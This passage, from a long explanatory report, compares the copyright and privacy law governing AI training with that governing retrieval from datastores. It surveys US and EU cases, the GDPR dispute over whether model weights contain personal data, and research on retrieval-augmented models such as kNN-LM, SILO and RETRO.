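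Cohere asked Judge Colleen McMahon to dismiss the claim about summaries, arguing that they conveyed facts and did not resemble the articles closely enough. She refused in November 2025 because the publishers had plausibly alleged that the summaries followed the articles' structure, style and tone, and a jury might find them substantially similar. The ruling did not decide whether Cohere had infringed or had a fair use defence.

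Judge Stein, who is hearing the cases against OpenAI in the same court, had reached a different result in April 2025, when he dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over ChatGPT's summaries of its articles. The summaries were bullet points that differed from the originals in style, tone, length and sentence structure. The two rulings are compatible if the outcome depends on how closely a summary follows the article.

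An older case, *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), supports that reading. A company sold English abstracts of Japanese news stories. The abstracts presented much the same information as the stories, in much the same order. The federal appeals court in New York found that 20 of the 22 abstracts before it infringed, and it rejected fair use. A company can therefore infringe by summarising news even if it copies no sentence word for word, though the court did not forbid reporting the underlying facts.

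### The argument from search engines

Developers can cite American cases that allowed search engines to copy whole works. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the federal appeals court in San Francisco found that Google's small preview images were fair use because they helped people find pictures. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan millions of books, keep the scans and show short snippets in response to searches. The court allowed the complete copies largely because the public saw so little of each book.

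These cases most help developers defend the index. Like the systems in those cases, a datastore holds complete copies that users never see in full and exists to find relevant text. If the answers give a fact and a link, a developer has a good argument that *Authors Guild* covers the copies needed to produce them.

Rulings that favored search tools help less when a chatbot gives a long answer. Google limited its snippets so that readers could not assemble a substitute for the book, and even a determined search could reveal only about 16% of the text. A chatbot can select the most useful parts of an article and join them into continuous prose. The federal appeals court in New York was less forgiving in *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), which concerned a service that let clients search television broadcasts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court found the search function somewhat transformative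 but rejected fair use because TVEyes made much of Fox's programming available without paying Fox.

News monitoring is an even closer comparison. Meltwater sent its clients the headlines and opening lines of articles that matched their search terms. It called itself a search engine, but a New York judge found in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013) that its excerpts were not fair use. Clients clicked through to the Associated Press stories less than 0.1% of the time. Click-through rates could also be a practical test for AI search, because it is hard to argue that answers help people find articles if almost nobody follows the links. Szpunar was more optimistic about traffic and thought that chatbots might complement the press rather than replace it.

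### The Perplexity lawsuits

Perplexity sells an answer engine, which searches the web and writes a reply with links to its sources. The lawsuits against it test the legality of retrieval more directly than the case against OpenAI, where the publishers mainly object to training.

Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, and the *New York Post* sued Perplexity in New York in October 2024. They alleged that it copied their articles into its index and reproduced them in answers, and they cited its invitation to users to "skip the links". Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster filed a similar suit in September 2025, and the *Chicago Tribune* and *The New York Times* followed that December. Several publishers also complained that Perplexity had attributed invented statements to them, which raises a trademark question.

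An August 2025 ruling in the Dow Jones case decided only that the New York court could hear the case. It did not decide whether indexing news articles is fair use, or whether an answer with links substitutes for the articles. The court must follow *Authors Guild*, *TVEyes* and *Comline*, so both sides have binding precedents to cite.

Perplexity faces claims in Japan too. The *Yomiuri Shimbun*, one of the country's largest newspapers, sued in Tokyo in August 2025 over nearly 120,000 articles, and two other newspaper companies, Nikkei and Asahi, sued together later that month. Japanese law is unusually favourable to training because it permits copying for data analysis when the purpose is not to let anyone enjoy the expression in the work. Under government guidance from 2024, this rule may not cover retrieval if the system is meant to output the retrieved text's creative expression. Another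 provision permits minor uses that accompany search results.

### Robots.txt and scraping

The way a developer accesses a page can also be illegal. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis, the publisher of *PCMag* and *Mashable*, argued that OpenAI violated this rule by ignoring its robots.txt files.

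Judge Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which asks people to stay away but does not stop them, so a crawler that ignores the file has not bypassed a barrier. Ziff Davis could still argue that the copying itself infringed its copyright.

A robots.txt file therefore has more legal force in Europe, at least against training. Under Szpunar's reading, an entry in the file can remove a work from the text and data mining exception. It is less clear that ignoring the entry to retrieve an article for a chatbot would count as circumventing an effective technical measure, because the file does not stop a crawler from accessing the article. A publisher worried about retrieval would be safer with a login or a paywall. KIberblick reports that a new common robots.txt signal, which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect, covers training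 but not retrieval.

Reddit's lawsuit against Perplexity and three scraping companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, concerns a stronger barrier, Google's defences against automated searches. Reddit alleges that the scrapers evaded these defences to collect Reddit posts from Google's results pages, and that Perplexity used the posts they collected. According to its October 2025 complaint, Reddit tested this by creating a post that only Google's crawler could reach, and the post appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

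Reddit relied on the ban on circumvention because its users generally own the copyright in what they write. The claim is not straightforward, since anyone can read Google's results in a browser and the defences belonged to Google. But those defences were designed to stop automated access, unlike a robots.txt file, which only makes a request.

Other American laws offer limited protection for openly available pages. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that scraping public profiles probably did not violate the main federal law against computer hacking. In 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed a claim by X, formerly Twitter, against the scraping company Bright Data, reasoning that X could not use its terms of service to create something like a copyright in posts its users owned. Publishers are in a better position than X because they usually own what they publish.

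### The two routes compared

The table shows the legal position for a developer in late 2026. The European entries on retrieval depend largely on Szpunar's opinion and could change when the Court of Justice rules.

| Act | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Training without a licence | Two trial judges found it fair for general-purpose chatbots; an appeals court found against a direct competitor | Generally lawful with lawful access, unless the rights holder has opted out |
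| Keeping a memorised work in the weights | Unsettled, and may be fair use | Infringing, according to the Munich court |
| Getting past a paywall to retrieve text | May be unlawful circumvention, even if the answer copies nothing | Can infringe, even if the answer gives only facts |
| Keeping unlicensed articles in a datastore | Depends on fair use, and probably on how much the answers reveal | Depends on the circumstances, including lawful access |
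| Answering with facts from an open page | The answer itself does not infringe | The answer itself does not infringe |
| Answering with a close retelling | May infringe, with a weaker fair use defence than training | Infringes if the reader no longer needs the original |
| Retrieving under a licence | Lawful within the licence's terms | Lawful within the licence's terms |

Unlicensed retrieval is most favorable relative to training when a European publisher has opted out of text and data mining but left its pages open. A developer can't rely on the text and data mining exception to train on those pages, but under Szpunar's test it may not infringe if it only retrieves them and answers with facts alone. This holds only if the developer hasn't circumvented a technical barrier. Szpunar would generally permit training on text that hasn't been opted out, so moving that text to a datastore gains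 the developer little and exposes it to a new claim over each answer.

A licence removes most of the legal doubts about retrieval, but only for the copies it covers. It has to let the developer store the articles, place them in a model's input and show users any material from them that appears in answers. A newspaper may be unable to grant all of these rights for agency reports or freelance work it does not own. Permission to retrieve does not include permission to train, so a developer that later uses the same articles to adjust a model needs another licence or a legal defence.

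When publishers sell access to their articles for use in AI answers, unlicensed retrieval becomes harder to defend in the United States. A court that shares the Copyright Office's doubts about summaries of retrieved news could count lost licence fees as harm, and each deal adds evidence of a market that an unlicensed competitor may be harming.

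## What does privacy law require of trained models and of searchable data?

A newspaper that licenses its articles to an AI developer cannot waive the privacy rights of the people they mention. In the European Union, those rights come mainly from the GDPR, which protects information about any identifiable living person, even if the information is true and already public. The GDPR applies to both training and retrieval. People have a clearer way to get a false or outdated statement about them removed from a datastore than from a model. But the operator of a datastore that contains names can't argue, as a model's developer might, that it holds no personal data.

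### What a developer owes the people in its training data

Suppose a local newspaper reports that police have charged a woman with fraud, but never reports her acquittal. A developer scrapes the story and trains a model on it.

Under the GDPR, a developer needs a lawful basis for using personal data. The law lists six, including consent, but developers can't ask everyone named on the web for permission, so they often rely on "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, explained how this basis applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a conversational assistant. It must need the personal data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way to achieve it. Finally, the rights and interests of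 the people concerned must not override the developer's interest, which depends partly on whether they could reasonably expect this use of their data. The Board suggested measures that could help a developer meet this last condition, such as obeying robots.txt files, skipping especially intrusive websites and letting people opt out before training starts.

The necessity test could affect whether developers train on personal details or retrieve them. If a system trained on text without personal details worked equally well by looking them up, its developer would find it harder to argue that training on them was necessary. The Board did not draw this conclusion, and a regulator would want evidence that the alternative works.

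The GDPR requires a further justification for using data about health, religion or political opinions. It separately restricts data about criminal offences, a restriction that would cover the fraud story. A developer can't assume that people have waived these protections just because the information is online.

The developer must also take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. The woman can ask the developer to correct or complete the record, and in some cases to erase it, and the developer normally has a month to respond. It is unclear whether she can demand a change to the model itself or only to what the chatbot tells people. That depends on whether the weights contain personal data.

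### The dispute over the weights

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that large language models do not store personal data. A model might split the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". In some contexts its weights make "ller" likely after "Mü", and in others they favor "he", which gives "Mühe", the German word for effort. In the authority's view, these are patterns in the language, not information about a woman named Mia Müller. It contrasted them with IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they point to a particular person or to something that person owns.

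The authority knew that researchers had extracted personal details from models, but it argued that such attacks take expertise and money, that checking the results requires the original training data, and that the attacks may be illegal. Under the Court's case law, information does not count as personal data if identifying someone from it would require disproportionate effort or unlawful means. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's input and output, and over the training data during training, but not over the finished model.

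The EDPB disagreed five months later. It wrote that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even if they no longer resemble the original text. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract those data from the model directly or obtain them by asking it questions, whether on purpose or by accident. This must hold for every person in the training data, given all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators should decide case by case, and the developer has to supply the evidence. Regulators should also consider direct access to the model, so a filter on the chatbot's answers may not be enough.

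The EDPB has the better argument. Any computer file breaks a name into smaller units, so splitting it into tokens does not show that the name is gone. Training software splits novels and song lyrics in the same way, yet models have reproduced them. Hamburg's point about effort is stronger than its point about tokens, because extracting details about an obscure person may well be impractical. But the difficulty varies between people and models, which is a reason to test each model rather than exempt them all.

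Few general-purpose chatbots could pass the EDPB's test, though, if it is read literally. A model would fail if it had learned a politician's birthplace in training and gave it correctly when asked.

Other German authorities also take a different view from Hamburg's. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), wrote that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the Baden-Wuerttemberg authority thinks people may be identifiable from the numbers an AI system uses to encode data. The EDPB's opinion guides regulators but does not bind the Court of Justice, which has the final word on what the GDPR means.

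### What can happen to an unlawfully trained model

A regulator can order a developer to delete a model that was trained unlawfully. The European Data Protection Board described this as a possible remedy, along with fines, a temporary restriction on using the data, and deletion of the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial deletion is impossible, the regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, so the regulator may consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

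The Board considered three situations in which a company goes on using such a model:

- **The developer uses it, and it retains personal data.** The unlawful training may make the later use unlawful too. If the developer relies on legitimate interests, the regulator should count the earlier violation when weighing those interests.
- **Another company uses it, and it retains personal data.** That company should have checked how the developer trained the model, for instance whether the data came from a security breach or whether a court had already found a violation.
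- **The model is anonymous.** The GDPR does not apply to its operation if that involves no personal data, although the regulator can still act against the training.

The HmbBfDI would apply something like the third rule to every language model. It wrote that violations during training do not make it unlawful for another company to use the resulting model. The EDPB allows this only if there is evidence that the model is anonymous, which gives developers a reason to keep personal details out of the weights. Feldman and colleagues' design might help, though it keeps out only some facts.

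### The Italian case against OpenAI

European regulators have rarely tested these powers. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, finding among other things that the company had started training without first identifying a lawful basis. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign.

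A Rome court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether the training was lawful. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its only EU establishment in February 2024, while the Italian proceedings were under way. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court held that the Garante should have transferred the whole case to Ireland because it had not reached a final decision by then.

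That may leave no authority able to rule on ChatGPT's launch. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue that Ireland may have no power over conduct from before February 2024, according to PPC Land, a news site that covers digital advertising. As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal.

Regulators have had more effect through pressure than through fines. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a training opt-out and age checks within weeks of the Italian ban. In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta started training in May 2025 after making it easier to object and adding output filters. The Irish regulator also went to court over X's use of public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed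 to stop using the posts at issue. The Italian authority restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek's use of Italian users' data in early 2025, according to its annual report (Garante Privacy, 2026).

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop Meta's AI training. In a preliminary ruling, it accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests as its lawful basis.

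### False statements about real people

A chatbot can also violate someone's privacy by making false claims about them. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence (Fortune, 2025). None of this was true, but the answer also included details that resembled his real life.

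The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint for Holmen in Norway in March 2025, arguing that OpenAI had violated the GDPR's duty of accuracy. It asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the statement and fine-tune the model. noyb (2025) also argued that OpenAI's Irish office did not control the model and was probably "pro forma", but the Irish regulator took over as lead authority. noyb's case page still lists the complaint as pending after 20 months. noyb had filed a similar complaint in Austria in April 2024 because, according to *Generative AI and data protection*, OpenAI had neither corrected a false statement about a person nor explained what data it held.

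OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT so that it no longer repeats the murder claim. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports noyb's objection that the false information may still be in the training data. That seems unlikely if ChatGPT made it up. Noyb attributed the improvement to web search, which ChatGPT had begun using for questions about people. Retrieval can make an answer accurate without correcting the weights, but the model may invent things again when it answers without searching.

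The case also raises the question of whether an invented statement is personal data. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. An accusation of murder, given in answer to a question about a real man, clearly appears factual. If the regulator agrees, OpenAI will have a duty to correct a statement that no source contained, so there may be no record to edit.

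### Proposals to change the GDPR

Developers may soon have a firmer legal basis under the GDPR for training models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. The part that delays some AI Act duties has been in force since July 2026, but the GDPR changes have not become law.

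The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, announced its position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would let companies rely on legitimate interests instead of consent when they use personal data to develop or operate an AI model or system. Many developers already do this, but the article would make the practice harder to challenge. Because the article also covers operating a system, it could help companies that run datastores.

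The Council also rejected the Commission's proposed new definition of personal data, which might have affected the dispute over weights. It wants to keep the GDPR's current definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

The European Parliament has yet to agree on its position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects it to do so in February 2027, after which it must negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the Parliament's political groups still far apart in October. Campaigners oppose the change, and noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation".

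### American orders to delete models

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, has ordered several companies to delete models. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them. Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed in 2021 to delete facial recognition models it had developed with customers' photos. The agency had accused it of misleading customers about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of customers who had deactivated their accounts. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

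These orders show that an American regulator can treat a model as the product of a privacy violation, whether or not it contains anyone's data. They are weaker precedents for large language models, because the models in these cases were narrow and much cheaper to replace, and because the companies settled rather than test the agency's powers in court. A regulator may hesitate to order the destruction of a model over a small part of its training data when the model cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

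If a developer puts the disputed records in a datastore, an order of this kind could require it to delete the records without affecting the language model. Using a datastore would not protect an encoder trained on the records, or a model later trained on answers containing them.

California's privacy law is closer to the EDPB's view. Since 2025 it has recognised that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it, although the law excludes most publicly available information.

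### The same duties applied to a datastore

If the fraud story is in a datastore, the operator can find it by searching for the woman's name. It can then give her a copy, add a note about her acquittal or delete the story. It must also deal with other copies, including vectors, cached pages and logs of past answers, but it can usually find them. Removing the story's influence from a trained model requires unlearning, which is much harder.

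The operator has the same duties from the start as any other company that keeps files on people. It needs a lawful basis for storing and using the story, and must meet the stricter rules for data about criminal offences. It should delete the story when it no longer needs it, and keep any private documents from users who shouldn't see them. The Hamburg paper doesn't remove these duties, because the HmbBfDI excluded only the model itself from the GDPR, not the personal data that the rest of an AI system processes.

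A business that searches its own personnel files already owes these duties to its staff, while a chatbot developer that copies a newspaper's archive takes on new ones. European countries protect the newspaper by exempting journalism from parts of the GDPR, but a chatbot that repeats the news may not qualify for the exemption.

### Could someone have a page delisted from a chatbot?

The closest precedent is *Google Spain* (2014). Mario Costeja González objected that a Google search for his name still led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to pay social security debts. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Google was responsible for its own use of personal data and could be required to remove such links from searches for a person's name, even if the newspaper had published the page lawfully and could keep it online. The court reasoned that searching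 for a name lets anyone assemble a profile of that person, which would otherwise be very difficult. Google can refuse if the public has a strong enough interest in finding the page, for example because the person is a politician.

This reasoning applies at least as well to a chatbot, which gives someone who asks about Costeja González a finished profile rather than links from which to assemble one. In 2022 the court added that a search engine must delist a page if the person shows that a significant part of the information is manifestly inaccurate, even if they have not first won a case against the website.

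In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of that function and submit to independent audits. The designation does not create a right to delisting, but it makes it harder to argue that *Google Spain* is irrelevant to ChatGPT.

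Delisting would be harder in a chatbot than in a list of links. The operator could stop the system from retrieving a page when someone asks about a person by name, while leaving the page available for other questions. But a user might describe the person without naming them, and the model might then write a search query that includes the name, so the operator would have to check the model's queries and the retrieved passages as well as the user's question. Even then, the model might have learned the same information in training and could repeat it without retrieving anything.

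### Which duties favour retrieval

The rights of access, correction and erasure favour retrieval, because an operator can find a record in a datastore, change it and show a regulator that it has done so. The requirement for a lawful basis does not clearly favour either design. Retrieval may help a developer show that it did not need to train on personal data, but the developer then has to justify keeping those data searchable. Delisting duties fall mainly on retrieval systems. A developer that trains on the open web and then adds a datastore has to meet the duties for both trained models and searchable data.

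Retrieval may also do more harm than training to people who rarely appear in the data. A model trained on one local story about the woman's fraud charge probably could not reproduce it, but a system with the story in its datastore could find it for anyone who asked. She would have a better chance of getting the story deleted from the datastore than from a model, but she would first have to learn that it was there.

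## How can a system use restricted text without training on it?

If a developer keeps a newspaper's articles out of training because of copyright, privacy or both, its system can still retrieve them from a datastore. The software either adds matching passages to the model's input or uses them to adjust the probability of each next word. In experiments, a datastore has made up for much of what a model loses by never training on news, books or email, especially names and facts. It helps less reliably with reasoning, which seems to depend mostly on the model's training. Both designs still copy the restricted text into the datastore, so they avoid legal claims about training but not about retrieval.

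### Nearest-neighbour language models

In *Generalization through Memorization* (2019), Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues described a way to change next-word probabilities directly. Their nearest-neighbour language model starts with an ordinary trained model. Software runs that model once over a collection of text, without changing its weights. At every position, it saves the next word in a datastore, along with a vector that represents the words before it. A 20-word sentence adds about 20 entries.

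When the model writes, the software turns the text so far into a vector and finds the closest vectors in the datastore. Khandelwal and colleagues used the closest 1,024. Each of these neighbours gets a weight of exp(−d), where d is its distance from the current vector, so closer neighbours count for more. The datastore's probability for a word, p_datastore, is the share of the total weight that belongs to neighbours followed by that word. The software then mixes this with the model's own prediction:

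p = λ·p_datastore + (1 − λ)·p_model

The datastore's weight, λ, ranges from 0 to 1. A λ of 0.25 worked best when the text resembled the model's training data, and 0.65 when it did not.

Suppose the text so far is "The council voted to close the pool in", and the datastore contains an article that says "Councillors agreed to shut the baths in March". The wording differs, but the two openings mean nearly the same thing, so their vectors should be close together. Say that neighbours followed by "March" hold 60% of the weight, while the model alone gives "March" a probability of 5%. With λ = 0.25, the result is

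p = 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.15 + 0.0375 = 0.1875

The datastore has almost quadrupled the probability of the right word.

Suppose the newspaper withdraws its article. If that was the only neighbour followed by "March", p_datastore falls to zero and the final probability falls to 0.0375. This is slightly lower than the model's own 0.05 because the datastore's entire share of the mixture now goes to other words. If two articles had each supplied 0.3, deleting one would matter much less. The other would hold 0.3 of the remaining 0.7, so p_datastore would be about 0.43 and the final probability would still be about 0.14. An operator who wants to remove a fact may therefore have to find every passage that supports it.

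Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59 on articles it had not seen. Letting the model look up text in a datastore of about three billion Wikipedia tokens lowered that to 13.73. Training the same kind of model on all three billion tokens gave a perplexity of 15.17, so looking the text up worked better than training on it.

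That was an easy case, because the model had already learned how Wikipedia articles read. A developer with restricted text is more likely to face a situation like the one in another test, where a model trained on Wikipedia had to predict books. Adding a datastore of books reduced its perplexity from 34.84 to 20.47, a little over 60% of the way to the 11.89 reached by a model trained on books. The datastore was most useful for rare patterns such as facts, names and near-duplicate sentences.

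### The SILO experiment

Min and colleagues built SILO to test this approach on the kinds of text that lead to lawsuits. They first assembled the Open License Corpus, 228 billion tokens from 17 sources, and sorted it by how freely others may use the text:

- **Public domain:** 31 billion tokens, mostly court opinions and other legal documents, with some old books.
- **Permissive software licences:** another 68 billion tokens, mostly computer code.
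- **Licences that require credit to the author:** another 129 billion tokens, including Wikipedia and many scientific papers.

The corpus is large but has relatively little text from books and news. It has 2.9 billion tokens of books, compared with 47 billion in the Pile, a widely used training set that contains a lot of copyrighted text. It has only about 0.2 billion tokens of news.

Min and colleagues trained three models, each with 1.3 billion weights. The first used only the public domain text, the second added the permissively licensed material, and the third used the whole corpus. Their main experiments used the second model, because the rest of the corpus requires attribution and nobody has settled how a language model should credit the people whose work it was trained on. The best-known SILO results therefore come from a model trained on less than half of the corpus, without Wikipedia.

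Without a datastore, SILO predicted court opinions about as well as Pythia, a model of similar size trained on the Pile. It did slightly better than Pythia on out-of-copyright books but worse on news, where its perplexity was 23.3, nearly double Pythia's 12.0.

They then gave SILO datastores of higher-risk text and tried two ways of using them. One was the nearest-neighbour method. The other used a standard keyword search to find the stored block of text that best matched the current words, then placed it in the model's input. The table gives the perplexities, where lower is better. The last column shows how much of the gap between SILO and Pythia the nearest-neighbour method closed. A figure above 100% means SILO did better than Pythia.

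| Text | SILO alone | With nearest neighbours | With a retrieved block | Pythia | Gap closed by nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| Research grant abstracts | 19.2 | 15.0 | 18.5 | 11.1 | 52% |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 9.1 | 52% |
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 16.8 | 12.0 | 135% |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 | 28% |
| Enron emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 116% |
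| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 26.0 | 33.7 | 23.0 | 75% |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 15.6 | 13.1 | 210% |
| Average | 19.0 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 11.3 | 91% |

The study's 91% figure is an average, and results varied widely by type of text. The method did worst on books, which are at the centre of the authors' lawsuits. It did best on clinical notes, news and emails, probably because these repeat a lot of wording, such as standard medical phrases, agency reports and quoted replies. A datastore that helps by matching repeated wording may also lead the system to copy it, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that SILO does not prevent copying from the datastore.

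The test also favoured SILO in two ways. First, each kind of text had its own datastore, drawn from the same collection as the test passages, whereas a commercial system would have to search everything at once. Second, Pythia had no datastore. With one, it improved too, and it stayed ahead of SILO on some kinds of text. A developer that trained on restricted text and also retrieved it could still have a better system than one that only retrieved it.

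On the other hand, each nearest-neighbour datastore held only about a billion tokens at most, and perplexity was still falling as the datastores grew.

### Removing and tracing Harry Potter

Min and colleagues tested how SILO performs when an author withdraws their work. For each of the seven Harry Potter novels, they compared a datastore of books that included the other six with one that included none of the series. SILO's average perplexity was 12.9 with the six novels and 16.5 without them, close to the 17.4 it scored with no datastore.

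Removal worked because SILO had never been trained on the novels. Pythia, whose training set included a large collection of pirated books, scored 10.1 without a datastore.

The researchers also checked whether they could trace a prediction to its source. In one example, a passage from the sixth novel breaks off after "a mass breakout from", and the next word is "Azkaban", a prison. The closest match in the datastore came from the fourth novel, where a character describes being sent to Azkaban. An operator could use such a match to tell a publisher which book influenced the output.

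These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the closest match explains a prediction. For books, the method combined 4,096 neighbours at each step, and the closest may have supplied only a small part of the final probability.

### RETRO

A nearest-neighbour model never reads the passages it finds. It only counts which words followed them. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), changed the network itself so that it could read them. Their system, RETRO, works in chunks of 64 tokens:

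1. Software turns the chunk that the model has just written or read into a vector.
2. It finds similar chunks in the datastore and fetches each one together with the text that followed it in the original document.
3. A small additional network converts these passages into a form that the main network can use.
4. The main network draws on the passages, at several of its layers, while it predicts the next chunk.

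RETRO learned to do this during training, when it retrieved from 600 billion tokens. For testing, the researchers expanded the datastore to 1.75 trillion tokens. With 7.5 billion weights, RETRO predicted most parts of the Pile better than Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion). On Natural Questions, the set of factual questions Lewis and colleagues used, it answered 45.5% correctly, compared with 30.4% for a similar model without retrieval.

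Some of RETRO's advantage came from copying. On one set of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 18.97 when it retrieved only from Wikipedia and 3.92 when it retrieved from the full datastore. Borgeaud and colleagues attributed part of this drop to copies of the test articles they had failed to remove. They also warned that keeping the whole training set in a datastore could worsen privacy problems, because the system can copy personal details directly.

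RETRO shows that a datastore can replace many of a model's weights, but it does not test whether a datastore can replace training on restricted text, because the researchers trained RETRO on the same collection that it searched. In another experiment, closer to what a developer would need, they froze the weights of a finished model and trained only the new retrieval parts, which made up less than 10% of the total. With 3% of the original amount of training text, the converted model performed almost as well as one trained with retrieval from the start. A developer could try the same conversion on a model trained on open text.

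### Larger datastores

Later researchers mostly returned to the simpler method of placing passages in the model's input, which works with almost any model. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced MassiveDS, an open datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens. In its experiments, performance kept improving as the datastore grew. With the full datastore, the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 answered 77.0% of TriviaQA's factual questions correctly, up from 64.1%. With less than a tenth of the datastore, it beat the 13-billion-weight version used without retrieval.

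Building the datastore also took much less computation than training on the same text. A small encoder processed each passage once, while training would have run a much larger network and adjusted its weights. For a fixed training budget, models with retrieval did better than models without it.

These results give developers a reason to use retrieval, but not necessarily a reason to keep text out of training. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) tested models of 30 million to 3 billion weights, drawing both the training text and the datastore from one web collection. In some runs the datastore contained text held out of training, and in others it contained text the model had already trained on. Retrieving text the model had trained on still gave 72–92% of the benefit of retrieving held-out text. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) also argues for this kind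 of reuse. A developer that may lawfully train on a text will therefore often want to retrieve it as well, and would keep it out of training only because of legal risk or the price of a training licence.

### Models trained to look facts up

*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025) sorts the contents of each sentence instead of sorting whole documents. A model that reads that Napoleon was born on 15 August 1769 can usefully learn that people have birth dates, but it does not need to store Napoleon's.

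The researchers had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then trained a smaller model to mark them in about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a datastore of 54.6 million facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769. In the training text, a lookup request preceded each value, and training rewarded the model for writing the request but not the value.

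In one test, the lookup model wrote short biographies and was scored on the share of its claims that a trusted source supported. With 382 million weights, it scored 31.9%. The same model trained in the ordinary way scored 14.0%, while Llama 2, with seven billion weights, scored 34.0%. On general tests of language understanding, the lookup model did about as well as the ordinary one.

Feldman and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Zhao's, built the larger successor described earlier. It can store any short stretch of text as a fact, not just subjects and relations. Their biggest datastore had 2.2 billion entries, drawn from Wikipedia and 90 billion tokens of web text. On SimpleQA, their 360-million-weight model matched GPT-4o mini and beat Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both are now old models and had to answer without looking anything up, so the comparison is stronger evidence about lookups than about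 the model's general ability.

The model's main weakness was choosing when and what to retrieve. Forcing it to look something up before it answered raised its scores by up to 9.3 points. Most of its errors about obscure subjects came from retrieving the wrong entry, and it rarely misused a correct one.

This design, which researchers call a limited-memory model, suits privacy law better than copyright law because it still trains on a writer's protected expression and leaves out only the facts. A developer that trained one on restricted novels would still copy them, and the model could still memorise their phrasing. With a news story about a woman charged with fraud, however, the software would probably remove her name and the charge from the training objective.

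A developer could combine the two approaches by training a limited-memory model on open text and then filling its datastore with short facts taken from restricted articles. Adding a new collection does not require retraining. Neither group tried this with text it had kept out of training. Extracting the facts would still involve copying the articles, but the datastore would contain much less protected expression than one holding complete articles.

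### Storage and speed

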